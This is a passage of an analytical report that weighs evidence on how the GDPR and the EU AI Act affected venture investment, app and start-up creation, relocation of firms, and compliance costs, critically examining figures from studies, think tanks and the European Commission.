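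The problem remained with more data. The final study found a larger fall in the number of deals than the draft had, and Martin and von Grafenstein put the fall in average deal size across the venture studies at up to 33.8%. Combining those figures again gives a total fall of about half, which is unreliable for the same reason as before.

ITIF has since used lower numbers. In *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), it reported a 26% fall in investment relative to the United States and cited a paper on European innovation policy. The figure appears to be the 26.1% fall in the number of deals, and the amount invested could have fallen by much more or much less.

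### American investors in Europe

A follow-up study examined which investors had pulled back. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, published it as a working paper in June 2025 and later replaced it with a substantially different version.

The June version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), covers 97,717 deals in the EU and the United States between 2014 and 2019. It sorts them by the location of the lead investor, who usually invests the most and does most of the checking before a deal. After May 2018, EU ventures closed 20.6% fewer deals with American lead investors, relative to American ventures, and the money in those deals fell by 13.2%. Deals led by European investors fell by 13.0% and the money in them by 4.5%, but neither change was statistically significant. NBER's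 summary of the paper, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year.

Many American investors kept investing in Europe, but in a secondary role. The probability that an EU deal included both European and American investors rose by about 37%, mostly because Americans joined rounds that Europeans led. (The rise is given as 37 percentage points in NBER's summary, which would mean the share had roughly doubled.) A European lead investor is likely to know the local regulator and can judge more easily whether a start-up complies. Jia and colleagues give the same explanation for a 14% fall in the average distance between EU ventures and their lead investors.

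Losing an American lead investor can matter to a start-up even if the amount of money stays the same. Lead investors give advice and introduce founders to customers and later buyers, and the largest funds are American. Jia and colleagues, summarising earlier findings in 2021, reported that after the GDPR the lead investor in a previous EU round was 31.7% less likely to lead the venture's next round, relative to the American trend.

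Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) revised the paper under the same title, with a new author in place of Jia. The revised version now uses a triple difference, which adds a comparison between industries that are more and less exposed to data rules.

| | June 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | EU and US ventures | Data-exposed and other industries, in Europe and the US |
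| Deals counted | Those with an American lead investor | Those with American investors and no EU investor |
| Fall in the number of deals | 20.6% | 19.2% |

The new design addresses the objection to the old one that the GDPR was not the only reason to avoid Europe in 2018. The United Kingdom, which these studies count as part of the EU, was negotiating its departure, and a large cut in American corporate tax had taken effect that January. If Brexit led American funds to turn down one in ten British deals in every industry, the June version would count those deals as losses from the GDPR. The revised version would not, because start-ups that use little data would have lost deals at the same rate. For the same reason, it addresses the worry that the 2021 study had picked up a general loss of confidence in Europe.

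The two percentages are close but measure different things. The 19.2% is the additional loss in data-exposed industries, so it leaves out any harm the GDPR did to all European start-ups alike. It also counts only deals without an EU investor. When an American fund that used to invest alone brings in an EU partner, the deal drops out of the count even though the start-up still gets its money. Mixed deals became more common, so some of the 19.2% probably reflects new partnerships. It would be wrong to quote the figure as a fall in American investment, and Jin and colleagues emphasise the loss of American leadership as well as capital.

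There is also some doubt about how the researchers classified the deals. In the June version, an EU country averaged 1.49 deals a month with an American lead investor and 1.73 with only American investors. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, because a deal with only American investors must have an American lead. It also amounts to 27% of all EU deals, whereas in the 2021 summary, deals with only foreign investors made up about 1.3% of the sample. The discrepancy matters because the revised paper's main result concerns this category.

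Both versions cover data-heavy businesses in general, not just AI. The June version counted a venture as data-related if a database had tagged it with a keyword such as "AI", "apps", "social media" or "e-commerce", so an online shoe shop and a developer of language models could be in the same group. AI start-ups may have lost more deals than the group as a whole, or enthusiasm for AI may have protected them.

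### How far to trust the comparison

Martin and von Grafenstein sharply criticise several other studies of the GDPR but are fairly accepting of this research. They call the falls large and say these would be worrying "if confirmed". They also agree that Europe may be losing American contacts as well as American money.

One reason for caution is that funding databases take time to fill up. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which uses a different database, warns that deals, particularly smaller ones, are often added later. Jia and colleagues assembled the data for their 2018 draft on 1 October 2018, the day after the period it covers ended. The final study may have had a similar problem, because its data end in April 2019 and the Center for Data Innovation quotes results up to that month from a version dated May 2019. European deals are smaller than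 American ones, with a median of $1.4 million against $3 million in the draft, so they may well reach the databases later. If so, European investment would appear to fall in the latest months even if it had not.

The 2021 study, however, found that the gap was largest in the first six months after May 2018 and then narrowed. A reporting lag would make the gap widest at the end of the period. Late reporting could therefore have inflated the estimate, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

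Many American companies must also follow the GDPR, so the venture studies may understate the harm to Europe. Motoki and Pinto (2025), in *Regulating data*, found that American firms exposed to the GDPR lost 0.7% to 1.1% of their market value relative to unexposed firms in a single week around its enforcement. The understatement is probably small, because a 1% loss in value is minor compared with a fall of a quarter in deals, and many American start-ups have no European customers in their first years.

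Capital that moved from Europe to America would bias the estimate in the opposite direction, as Jia and colleagues acknowledged in their 2018 draft. Figures in NBER's summary put a rough limit on this effect. In 2014, American investors made about 200 deals a month at home and 80 in the EU. After the GDPR, they made about 350 at home and 50 in the EU. Even if all 30 lost EU deals had moved to America, they would explain only a fifth of the increase there.

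So most of the widening gap came from growth in the United States. The studies' assumption most open to doubt is that Europe would have shared in that growth without the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that the American AI boom explains the gap in cloud storage, but they do not apply the argument to the venture studies, where it seems at least as relevant. American funds had a good reason to invest at home regardless of the EU's rules, because promising AI companies were nearby.

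The revised design doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since AI companies are concentrated in the data-exposed industries. The comparison with other countries only partly solves it, because those countries included China and Israel, whose own AI industries were growing.

Figures by sector suggest that the AI boom does not fully explain the fall in EU deals. In the May 2019 version, the number of EU deals fell by 32.4% in information technology, 26.1% in healthcare and 21.3% in finance. A boom in AI should have opened a gap mainly in information technology.

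The GDPR probably put off some American investors in 2018 and 2019, particularly from leading deals in young companies that rely on data. A fall of about a fifth in such deals is plausible, but may be too high an estimate given the AI boom. The estimates of the money invested deserve less confidence because they changed so much between versions. In 2021, Jia and colleagues reported that foreign investors' deals in the EU had become 42% smaller on average. In the version published four years later, the estimated fall in the total invested in American-led deals was only 13%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the estimated falls in the number of deals were much more consistent, at 22% and 21%. Jia and Wagman received support for the research from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy group.

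### Whether the loss lasted

The researchers' own evidence on how long the effect lasted is mixed. In 2021, Wagman told AdExchanger that newer data showed the pace of EU investment falling by half in late 2019 and 2020, which he linked to the pandemic. But Martin and von Grafenstein cite figures in which European venture investment kept growing until 2021. Deals reported late could explain part of the discrepancy, since Wagman's data ended only months before he spoke. The June 2025 paper covers investment only through the end of 2019, and according to NBER's summary, the pullback by American investors had already eased by then. Investors may have learned what regulators actually enforced, or found European partners to deal with the rules for them.

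Later investment totals cannot settle whether the GDPR affected venture capital, because AI funding has swung so widely that the effect of a 2018 law would be very hard to see. According to the OECD, venture investment in AI firms worldwide fell from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $123.6 billion in 2023, then rose to $258.7 billion in 2025, while the GDPR stayed the same.

| Location of AI firms | Venture capital in 2025 | Share of world total |
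|---|---|---|
| United States | $194.0 billion | 75% |
| EU (27 countries) | $15.8 billion | 6% |
| China | $13.9 billion | 5% |
| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion | 5% |

A few deals can also dominate a year. In 2025, the French model developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion, roughly an eighth of the EU's total. In the United Kingdom, three deals made up about half of the total. A country could lose a quarter of its small early deals without visibly changing these totals. The OECD also warns of late reporting, so the 2025 count of small deals is probably still incomplete.

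AdExchanger reported that total investment in EU start-ups was flat between 2017 and 2018, while it grew by 50% in the United States and elsewhere. If EU investment would otherwise have grown at the same rate, it was a third lower in 2018 than it could have been. Defenders of the GDPR sometimes point out that European investment rose after 2018, but investment can rise and still fall behind other regions.

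The venture capital gap between Europe and America that has opened since 2022 is also hard to attribute to the GDPR. AI firms in the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR, attracted nearly as much venture capital in 2025 as those in the whole EU, though the UK economy is about a sixth of the size. Data protection law therefore cannot explain why the UK attracted so much more for its size. Europe and America also differ in other ways, including the depth of their capital markets.

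The estimated effect is also too small to explain most of the gap. A generous estimate would assume that the 26.1% fall in deals still applied in full in 2025 and that it applied to money as well. Without the GDPR, the EU's AI firms would then have raised $21.4 billion instead of $15.8 billion. American firms would still have raised nine times as much, rather than the actual twelve times.

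## Founding, closure and relocation of AI firms

A fall in venture deals matters to a country's AI capability mainly if it leaves the country with fewer or weaker firms. Rules can also reduce the number of firms directly, by discouraging founders, forcing firms to close or driving them abroad. There is little evidence on the founding and closure of AI firms, and the best-known study of the GDPR's effect on founding and closure is about phone apps.

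### Apps that vanished in 2018

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until autumn 2017. Around 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. By the end of that year, the store had lost almost a million of its 2.8 million apps. The number of new apps fell by 47.2% after the law took effect.

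Janßen and colleagues attribute both changes to the GDPR. In their October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as the user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely as others to disappear within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%).

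Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to work with more recent versions of Android, and it then deleted those that developers had not updated. Google had never removed old apps on this scale. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018 and about half a million by the end of April, weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR.

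Google's clear-out could also explain some of the evidence that Janßen and colleagues cite for the GDPR's effect. They note that the vanished apps had received few updates, as one would expect if Google was deleting outdated apps. Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so apps that asked for such data would have disappeared more often even without the GDPR.

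The comparison between countries doesn't show a distinct effect on European developers either. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues infer that the GDPR affected developers everywhere. But Europe brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so a simpler explanation is that Google removed apps worldwide. Even if the GDPR was responsible, these figures would not show that European developers had fallen behind. Martin and von Grafenstein also doubt the study.

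The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss as an effect of Google's rules, because it was about as large in Apple's store, where those rules did not apply. But the number of new apps began to fall in both stores in the second half of 2017, which may be because developers were anticipating the GDPR or because the app market was maturing. In Google's store, the number fell from about 200,000 a quarter before the GDPR to 100,000 afterwards, and then to about 60,000 in 2020. A single rise in costs in 2018 would not obviously cause a second large fall two years later.

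### The value of the missing apps

Janßen and colleagues also estimated that the loss of apps due to the GDPR would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the benefit people get from apps beyond what they pay for them, by 32%.

The estimate depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed, because if they could predict it perfectly, higher costs would deter only apps that few people wanted. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%, the number that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40.0%. These falls are similar, so many of the missing apps would probably have been popular.

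It also depends on how easily people can replace a missing app with another. The researchers measured this with a number, here called $s$, that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that apps are perfect substitutes for one another. They estimated it at 0.36. In their model, the value $V$ of a store with $N$ apps is then roughly

$$V \propto N^{1-s}$$

If the store has 47.2% fewer apps, its value falls to about $0.528^{0.64} = 0.66$ of what it was, a loss of about a third. The full model gives a loss of 32%.

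The welfare estimate is therefore only as reliable as the claim that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps. If the law caused half of it, the same formula gives a loss of 16%. The estimate also leaves out any value people place on better privacy.

### From apps to AI firms

An app disappearing is much less serious than an AI firm closing. One developer can publish dozens of apps, and registering with the Play Store costs a one-time fee of $25. The apps that left in 2018 accounted for only about 3.3% of usage. App developers also earned around two thirds of their revenue from advertising, which often relies on tracking users. A firm that sells inspection software to factories doesn't rely on that revenue.

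The point about unpredictable success applies better to AI. If nobody can tell in advance which start-ups will thrive, a rule that deters a tenth of founders will deprive the country of about a tenth of its future successes, perhaps including a rare frontier-model developer. AI founders and their investors probably know more about their chances than phone game developers do, so the loss would be somewhat smaller.

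A rule's effect on closures is hard to detect because so many start-ups fail anyway. Michiel Scheffer, president of the European Innovation Council (EIC), the EU's main funder of innovative start-ups, puts the failure rate at around 50% within five years in both Europe and the United States (Science|Business, *In some cases, partial relocation is unavoidable*).

### New AI firms after the AI Act was proposed

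A student thesis completed in December 2025 tested whether the AI Act discouraged founders. It used Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023 and compared the EU with the United States before and after April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the law. The number of new AI firms in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States. The result held in several further checks, including comparisons with the rest of the world. The GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect.

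The thesis is weaker evidence than a journal article, and its summary doesn't give the size of the fall. The contrast between the two laws is also odd, since the AI Act was still a draft in 2021. Founders may have cared more about a law aimed specifically at AI. But much of the fall after 2021 may have had other causes, and several are plausible.

The most obvious confounder is the American AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. One remedy is to end the analysis that month, which would leave 19 months after the proposal, enough to see whether the gap had already opened.

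Interest rates also rose sharply in the United States and Europe in 2022. European start-ups that relied on American investors could have suffered more than American ones if those investors cut back first on deals abroad. Europe also faced an energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

A third possible cause is late recording, as with venture deals. Databases such as Crunchbase often add a start-up only when it raises money or attracts press coverage, which can take years. Suppose Europeans and Americans each start 1,000 AI firms a year, and the database eventually lists them all. If after one year it lists 800 of the American firms but only 600 of the European ones, the latest figures will wrongly show 25% fewer new European firms than American ones.

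Janßen and colleagues had the same problem with apps, because they found only 44% in the quarter of their launch. They solved it by comparing each group of new apps at the same age, for example by counting only those found within two quarters. Researchers could do the same for start-ups by using old copies of the database.

A triple difference would be a better test of the AI Act itself. The proposed Act put heavy requirements on software for hiring and credit and hardly any on video games. If it discouraged founders, the number of new European firms in hiring and credit should have fallen more than the number in gaming, relative to the same industries in America.

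The thesis is weak evidence that the AI Act caused the fall in new firms relative to the United States, because that fall would probably have appeared by 2023 even without the law. Some founders plausibly did wait to see what the law would require.

### The unicorns that left Europe

The most widely repeated figure about relocation is that close to 30% of the "unicorns" founded in Europe, meaning start-ups that came to be worth more than $1 billion, moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021. Draghi used it in September 2024, just after complaining that "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" held back innovative companies at every stage. His remarks appear in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Draghi's Report* (2024).

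His report gives the underlying count as 40 of 147 unicorns, according to Legal Dive. *In search of EU unicorns* (Testa, Compañó and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the same numbers. Of the 40, 32 moved to the United States, seven to the United Kingdom and one to Israel.

The percentage may be too high. The study's annex lists the 147 unicorns, all headquartered in the EU, and a separate table lists the 40 that moved. If the 40 are in addition to the 147, the share that left is 40 out of 187, or 21%.

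These moves provide almost no evidence about the effect of the AI Act. The data end in June 2021, about ten weeks after the Commission proposed the law, and the companies that moved were all founded between 1990 and 2016. They include Skype and the database company MySQL. The study's short descriptions mention AI or machine learning for only two of the 40 companies, although a few others, such as the automation company UiPath, also sell AI software.

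The GDPR does not convincingly explain the relocations either. Testa and colleagues date UiPath's move from Bucharest to New York to 2015, before the EU adopted the GDPR. The companies that moved to the United Kingdom remained subject to it. Testa and colleagues did not study motives in depth, but they mention easier access to capital, larger markets and networks of investors and entrepreneurs. In the foreword, Mariya Gabriel, then the EU's innovation commissioner, also blames poor access to finance.

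*歐盟監管枷鎖拖累AI發展 企業採用率未達標且三成新創外移* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from December 2026 on EU regulation and AI, repeated the figure without its dates. It stated that about 30% of the EU's most promising start-ups and growing firms had chosen to leave, and gave strict and complex rules as a main reason. A reader would naturally take this to describe what AI firms are doing now.

### How many start-ups move

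Ordinary start-ups relocate far less often than unicorns, which are a tiny and unusual group. Domnick, Compano and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence on startup relocation*, put the rate at between 3.3% and 4.3% for European start-ups with venture capital and at most 0.5% for similar firms without it. Weik, Achleitner and Braun, of the CEFS research centre at the Technical University of Munich, found a rate of 6% among 11,000 venture-backed start-ups in 17 European countries. *The new argonauts*, which draws on 20 years of records from the funding database VentureXpert, reports that 1.4% of venture-backed firms moved between countries. The European Innovation Council's *EIC Impact Report 2026* gives a rate of 1% for the companies the council backs, though the council has an interest in showing that they stay.

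Surveys of founders give much higher numbers. South Summit's *Why European startups don't scale* cites a 2025 survey by the investment firm Atomico in which 15% of founders said they had moved their headquarters to another country. Whelan's *How Ireland can retain the tech giants of the future* mentions a survey of only 60 founders in early 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
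| South Summit | Founders who considered moving but stayed | 42% |
| Whelan | Founders considering a move to the US | about 33% |
| South Summit | Founders who say they moved their headquarters | 15% |
| CEFS | Recorded moves, venture-backed firms | 6% |
| Domnick and colleagues | Recorded moves, venture-backed firms | 3.3–4.3% |
| *The new argonauts* | Recorded moves, venture-backed firms | 1.4% |
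| European Innovation Council | Recorded moves, firms it backs | 1% |
| Domnick and colleagues | Recorded moves, firms without venture capital | 0.3–0.5% |

Founders who consider moving may never do so, so the figures for intentions are better evidence of dissatisfaction than of departures. Atomico's 15% counts actual moves, but only 57% of the founders who had left chose the United States, and some of the others may have moved within Europe. Founders who have moved may also be more willing to answer a survey on the subject.

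Relocation matters even though few start-ups move. In the CEFS study, the 6% that moved accounted for 17% of the value created by the whole group. This helps to explain why the share of firms that move is so much higher among unicorns. Ambitious firms are more likely to move, and a firm that moves to America may find it easier to raise the money that makes it a unicorn.

Comparing EU countries helps test whether EU rules drive these moves. Science|Business reports that 14.9% of Romania's venture-backed start-ups in the Joint Research Centre's data left the country, compared with 1.9% in Italy and Spain. The GDPR applies in all three countries. Differences in enforcement might explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain an eightfold one. Smaller home markets and a shortage of local investors are more likely explanations.

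According to Domnick and colleagues, 97% of companies that relocate keep some operations in their home country, and only about three quarters of their chief executives move. Some companies just set up a parent company in the American state of Delaware and transfer no staff. Europe then loses some control over the company, and perhaps tax revenue, but may keep the engineers who build its products. A few of these firms may grow faster at home with American money.

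### Why founders say they left

The most detailed account of founders' reasons for relocating is the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026). The researchers contacted 440 companies and used interviews with 71, of which 55 had gone to the United States and 13 to the United Kingdom. (The study's summary mistakenly says that they interviewed all 440.) Most of the 71 were in digital technology, and the rest were in biotechnology or clean technology. The sample is not representative and includes no similar firms that stayed for comparison.

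Founders most often said they wanted a larger market and more funding. The most important immediate trigger was investors' preference for US-based companies. In 11 cases, investors had explicitly asked the company to move, and other founders expected the same request in a later funding round. These answers fit the statistical evidence. Weik, Achleitner and Braun found that foreign venture capital, particularly from the United States, strongly predicted relocation, and *The new argonauts* reports that firms move to places with more investors.

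Founders also complained about regulation, though this was a less important complaint. Many saw the AI Act as a barrier that slows experimentation and adds compliance work when a young firm most needs speed. They also found the GDPR uncertain and expensive to follow. Their complaints extended well beyond these two laws, including to labour law and monthly tax filings in Germany and the need for a notary to issue shares. Many objected more to dealing with different rules in each member state than to any one law.

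The timing again limits what the interviews can show about the AI Act. The researchers looked for companies that had moved between 2010 and 2024, but the Act's first bans did not apply until February 2025. Some founders may have left because they expected the law to be burdensome. Others were probably giving their current opinion of a law that had played no part in their decision years earlier.

Moving the headquarters is also a poor way to escape either law, because a firm that moves to Boston and keeps its European customers still has to comply with both. All 71 companies kept part of their business in Europe, typically their engineers. They gained a legal form that American investors prefer, and simpler tax and employment rules for the staff they hired in the United States.

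Some European founders register their first company in the United States and open a European office later, instead of starting in Europe and then moving. The European Investment Bank interviewed several of them and found that their reasons were much the same as those of founders who moved. Relocation statistics miss these firms, and a database that sorts companies by headquarters would count them as American start-ups, which makes Europe look less entrepreneurial than it is.

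## Compliance costs and legal uncertainty

Founders who left Europe complained that the GDPR and the AI Act were expensive to follow and hard to interpret. These are separate problems, because a government can make a rule clearer without weakening it. Most published estimates cover only compliance costs.

### One rule, two firm sizes

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) quantifies the fixed costs that weigh on small firms. CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, led the work for the European Commission before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The study estimates what a firm without a quality management system (a documented set of procedures for checking its own products) would pay in the first year to bring one high-risk AI product to market.

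The figures come from a medical software specialist at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees. Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up costs are fixed, as are the whole of the yearly audit and the salary of one person to oversee the system. For a firm with $n$ employees, up to 100, their lower estimate in euros works out as

$$\text{cost} = 167{,}100 + 97{,}300 \times \frac{n}{100}$$

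| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The smaller firm has a tenth of the staff but pays about two thirds as much, so its cost per employee is more than six times as high. The model probably exaggerates the cost for very small firms, because it includes €62,400 for a full-time overseer at the ten-person firm. Such a firm would probably hire a consultant for a few days a month instead.

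Established firms have a further advantage. A firm with 50 employees would pay €159,000–202,000 if it already had a quality system and €216,000–319,000 if it started from nothing. In either case, it could reuse the system for its next product. Some firms told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated products altogether, which would reduce total compliance spending but also leave the country with fewer products.

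Surveys of what firms spent to comply with the GDPR disagree widely. Among those Renda and colleagues collected, one found that nine in ten small and medium-sized firms in Dublin had spent €5,000, while another, by the privacy software company DataGrail, found that 74% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than $100,000.

### Profits after the GDPR

Company accounts are a better guide than firms' own estimates. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), a working paper and the most widely quoted study of these accounts, covers patent-holding firms in 61 countries. It measures a firm's exposure to the GDPR by the share of output that its industry, in its country, sold to the EU in 2010, and compares more and less exposed firms before and after 2018. Profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% at exposed firms. Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology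 companies but did not change significantly at large ones.

The published version of the study, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), no longer supports these figures. Frey and Presidente changed the sample and the method, and the average effect disappeared. Vinals Musquera and Brennen still cited the figures in April 2026.

| | 2022 working paper | 2024 article |
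|---|---|---|
| Countries | 61 | 31 |
| EU firms | Included | Excluded |
| Measure of exposure | All sales to the EU | Sales to EU consumers |
| Profits, all industries | −8% | No significant change |
| Sales, all industries | −2% | No significant change |
| Profits, technology firms | Almost double the average fall at small firms | −2.1% |
| Sales, technology firms | No significant change at large firms | No significant change |

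The 2024 article is more convincing than the working paper. In the working paper, a slowdown in the European economy could have looked like an effect of the GDPR, because it would also have hurt firms that sold a lot to Europe. The article adjusts for growth in the European industries that each group of firms traded with, which required leaving out EU firms. It also counts only sales to consumers, whose data the law protects. Frey and Presidente still do not claim to prove that the GDPR caused the fall in technology firms' profits.

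The other accounting figures do suggest compliance costs. At technology firms that were highly exposed to EU consumers, exceptional expenses rose by about 23% and staff costs by about 11%, but ordinary operating expenses did not change. This pattern is consistent with firms buying new IT systems and hiring data protection officers. Profits began to fall in 2017, as firms prepared for the law, and the effect was no longer detectable from 2019. However, the study has much less data for 2019, so the costs may have lasted longer.

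The evidence that small firms lost more profit also became weaker. Frey and Presidente found that profits fell about 2 percentage points more at small firms when they measured size by number of employees, but they found no difference when they measured it by sales. Their database contains too few small firms to settle whether small firms lost more.

Every firm in the main 2024 sample was based outside the EU, so the GDPR evidently imposed costs on Europe's competitors too. European firms are at a disadvantage mainly because some competitors sell only outside Europe and others usually have a smaller share of European customers. Johnson (2023) reviews the wider literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and concludes that most, but not all, studies of the GDPR find harm to firms.

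### The €31 billion estimate

In 2021 Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, wrote that the proposed AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20% (*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). He based the €31 billion estimate on the study by Renda and colleagues. CEPS replied that he had misused its numbers.

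Both sides started from an imaginary AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of meeting each of the five main requirements for high-risk systems:

| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

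The total is 17% of the development cost. To estimate the cost for the whole EU, Renda and colleagues divided a forecast of AI spending in 2025, €66.3 billion, by €170,000 to get a number of systems. They then multiplied that number by the cost per system and made three adjustments.

| Step | EU cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems pay the full cost | €11.4 billion |
| Only the 10% that are high-risk pay | €1.14 billion |
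| Subtract work that firms would do anyway (36%) | €0.73 billion |
| Add the cost of having systems assessed | €1.45 billion |

Mueller's figure corresponds to the first row, which totals €31.3 billion over 2021–2025. The full calculation totals €4.4 billion for the same years. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objects that most of the costs apply only to high-risk systems, and this assumption explains nearly all of the difference.

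Mueller defended his figure by saying that sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35% of the European economy. He told Tech Monitor that the Commission had chosen 10% arbitrarily. CEPS answered that the law covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not a timetabling tool. Even if Mueller were right about the 35%, the five-year cost would be about €11 billion rather than €31 billion.

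His criticism of the 10% figure is fair, since the figure was an assumption, not a measurement. The Commission expected a share between 5% and 15%, which would put the 2025 cost between about €0.7 billion and €2.2 billion.

They also disagreed about work that firms would do without the law. The Commission argued that companies have to make their software accurate anyway to sell it. Mueller replied that, if so, the law was unnecessary. The 36% discount is a rough guess based on how much data each industry uses, but it matters far less than the share of high-risk systems. Without the discount, the estimate for 2025 would rise from €1.45 billion to €1.87 billion.

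Mueller's estimate of the cost to a small business was closer to the source than CEPS admitted. He gave a maximum of €400,000 for one high-risk product, and CEPS said that its own numbers were different. But in the study by Renda and colleagues, the highest first-year cost for a firm with 100 employees is €401,450. The main problem is that Mueller applied this worst case to firms that might have only 50 employees, for which the study's maximum is €319,000.

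Mueller also said that €400,000 would take about 40% of a small firm's profits. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, explained that this figure assumes a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. Most of the cost falls in the first year. After that, the firm would pay €71,400 a year, or about 7% of its profits. Mueller said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that his headline estimate accounted for quality systems, but the projection totalling €31.3 billion does not include them.

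The lower estimate, €1.45 billion, is also flawed, and the true cost could be well above or below it. Renda and colleagues valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts they consulted considered too low for AI specialists. They also excluded external legal advice and the cost of launching a product late. These choices lowered the estimate, but treating a single €17 million project as if it were 100 small systems, each with its own paperwork, raised it.

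The study's 2021 estimates also predate the law's chapter on general-purpose models, which the member states and Parliament added during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The estimates therefore do not cover the costs for frontier developers.

A later estimate from the trade group DIGITALEUROPE is €3.3 billion a year. It appears in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, whose headline repeats the older €31 billion figure. The €3.3 billion figure matches Renda and colleagues' upper estimate of compliance costs for the AI industry worldwide, so it may not be independent evidence.

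If the €1.45 billion estimate is roughly right, the AI Act would add about 2% to total AI spending in the EU, but about 22% to spending on high-risk systems. A 22% increase could seriously discourage a start-up that sells hiring software, but the added cost would matter much less to a country's AI industry as a whole. Nobody has measured the actual cost of the high-risk duties because they do not apply yet.

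Some of the cost will also fall on foreign companies. Mueller warned in 2021 that the law would help foreign competitors take market share from European businesses. Nagrath (2026), another ITIF author, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, arguing that American firms will pay a disproportionate share because they supply most of the AI used in Europe. American chatbots, for example, account for more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Both could be partly right if American firms pay most of the total while small European firms pay more relative to their size. But costs to American suppliers do little to explain why Europe is behind.

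### What the Commission expects to save

In November 2025, the European Commission estimated that its proposed reforms of digital law would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (*Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025). That figure covers laws on data and cybersecurity as well as AI. For the AI Act, Eunews (2025) reports expected savings of at least €225 million a year from simpler technical documentation for small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger companies.

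That is about 15% of the yearly cost that Renda and colleagues projected for 2025. The comparison is loose because the two estimates use different methods and cover different firms. The European Commission was also arguing for its own proposal, and these are forecasts rather than measured savings. The Commission expected far larger savings, up to €150 billion a year, from digital "business wallets" for exchanging official documents, assuming that every company in the EU would use one.

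### Delays on both sides of the Atlantic

In an October 2025 survey, the App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, asked such companies in Europe and America whether regulation had delayed their products. Nearly 60% of the European companies said yes, compared with 44% of the American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, in the news site Semafor). A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, mostly because of data handling and safety checks.

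Even under America's looser rules, almost half of the small technology companies in the survey reported delays. The survey suggests that if Europe adopted American rules, the share of delayed companies might fall by about 16 percentage points rather than the full 60. EU rules may also have caused some of the American delays, in which case the 16 points would understate the effect of European law.

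The survey has other limits. The App Association campaigns for lighter rules, and companies that resent regulation may have been more likely to respond. The reported results count a one-week delay the same as a one-year delay. The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply, so existing laws such as the GDPR, or preparation for future ones, must have caused most of the European delays.

### Why doubt delays investment

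A firm may postpone a project because a rule is unclear even if the rule turns out to be mild. Suppose a firm can spend €1 million on an AI product and will not be able to recover the money. A regulator will decide next year how to read a rule. Under a lenient reading the product will earn €1.4 million, and under a strict one €0.8 million, with equal chances of each (the numbers are invented). The expected profit, in millions of euros, is

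$$\text{invest now: } 0.5 \times 1.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.1$$

$$\text{wait a year: } 0.5 \times (1.4 - 1) + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.2$$

The firm does better to wait because it can drop the project if the strict reading prevails. If the regulator had announced from the start a rule under which the product earns €1.1 million, the firm would have invested at once. The average burden is the same in both cases, so only the uncertainty causes the delay. But if waiting lets a rival get ahead and costs the firm more than €100,000, the firm should invest immediately. Legal uncertainty should therefore delay investment less where companies are racing each other, as the developers of frontier models are.

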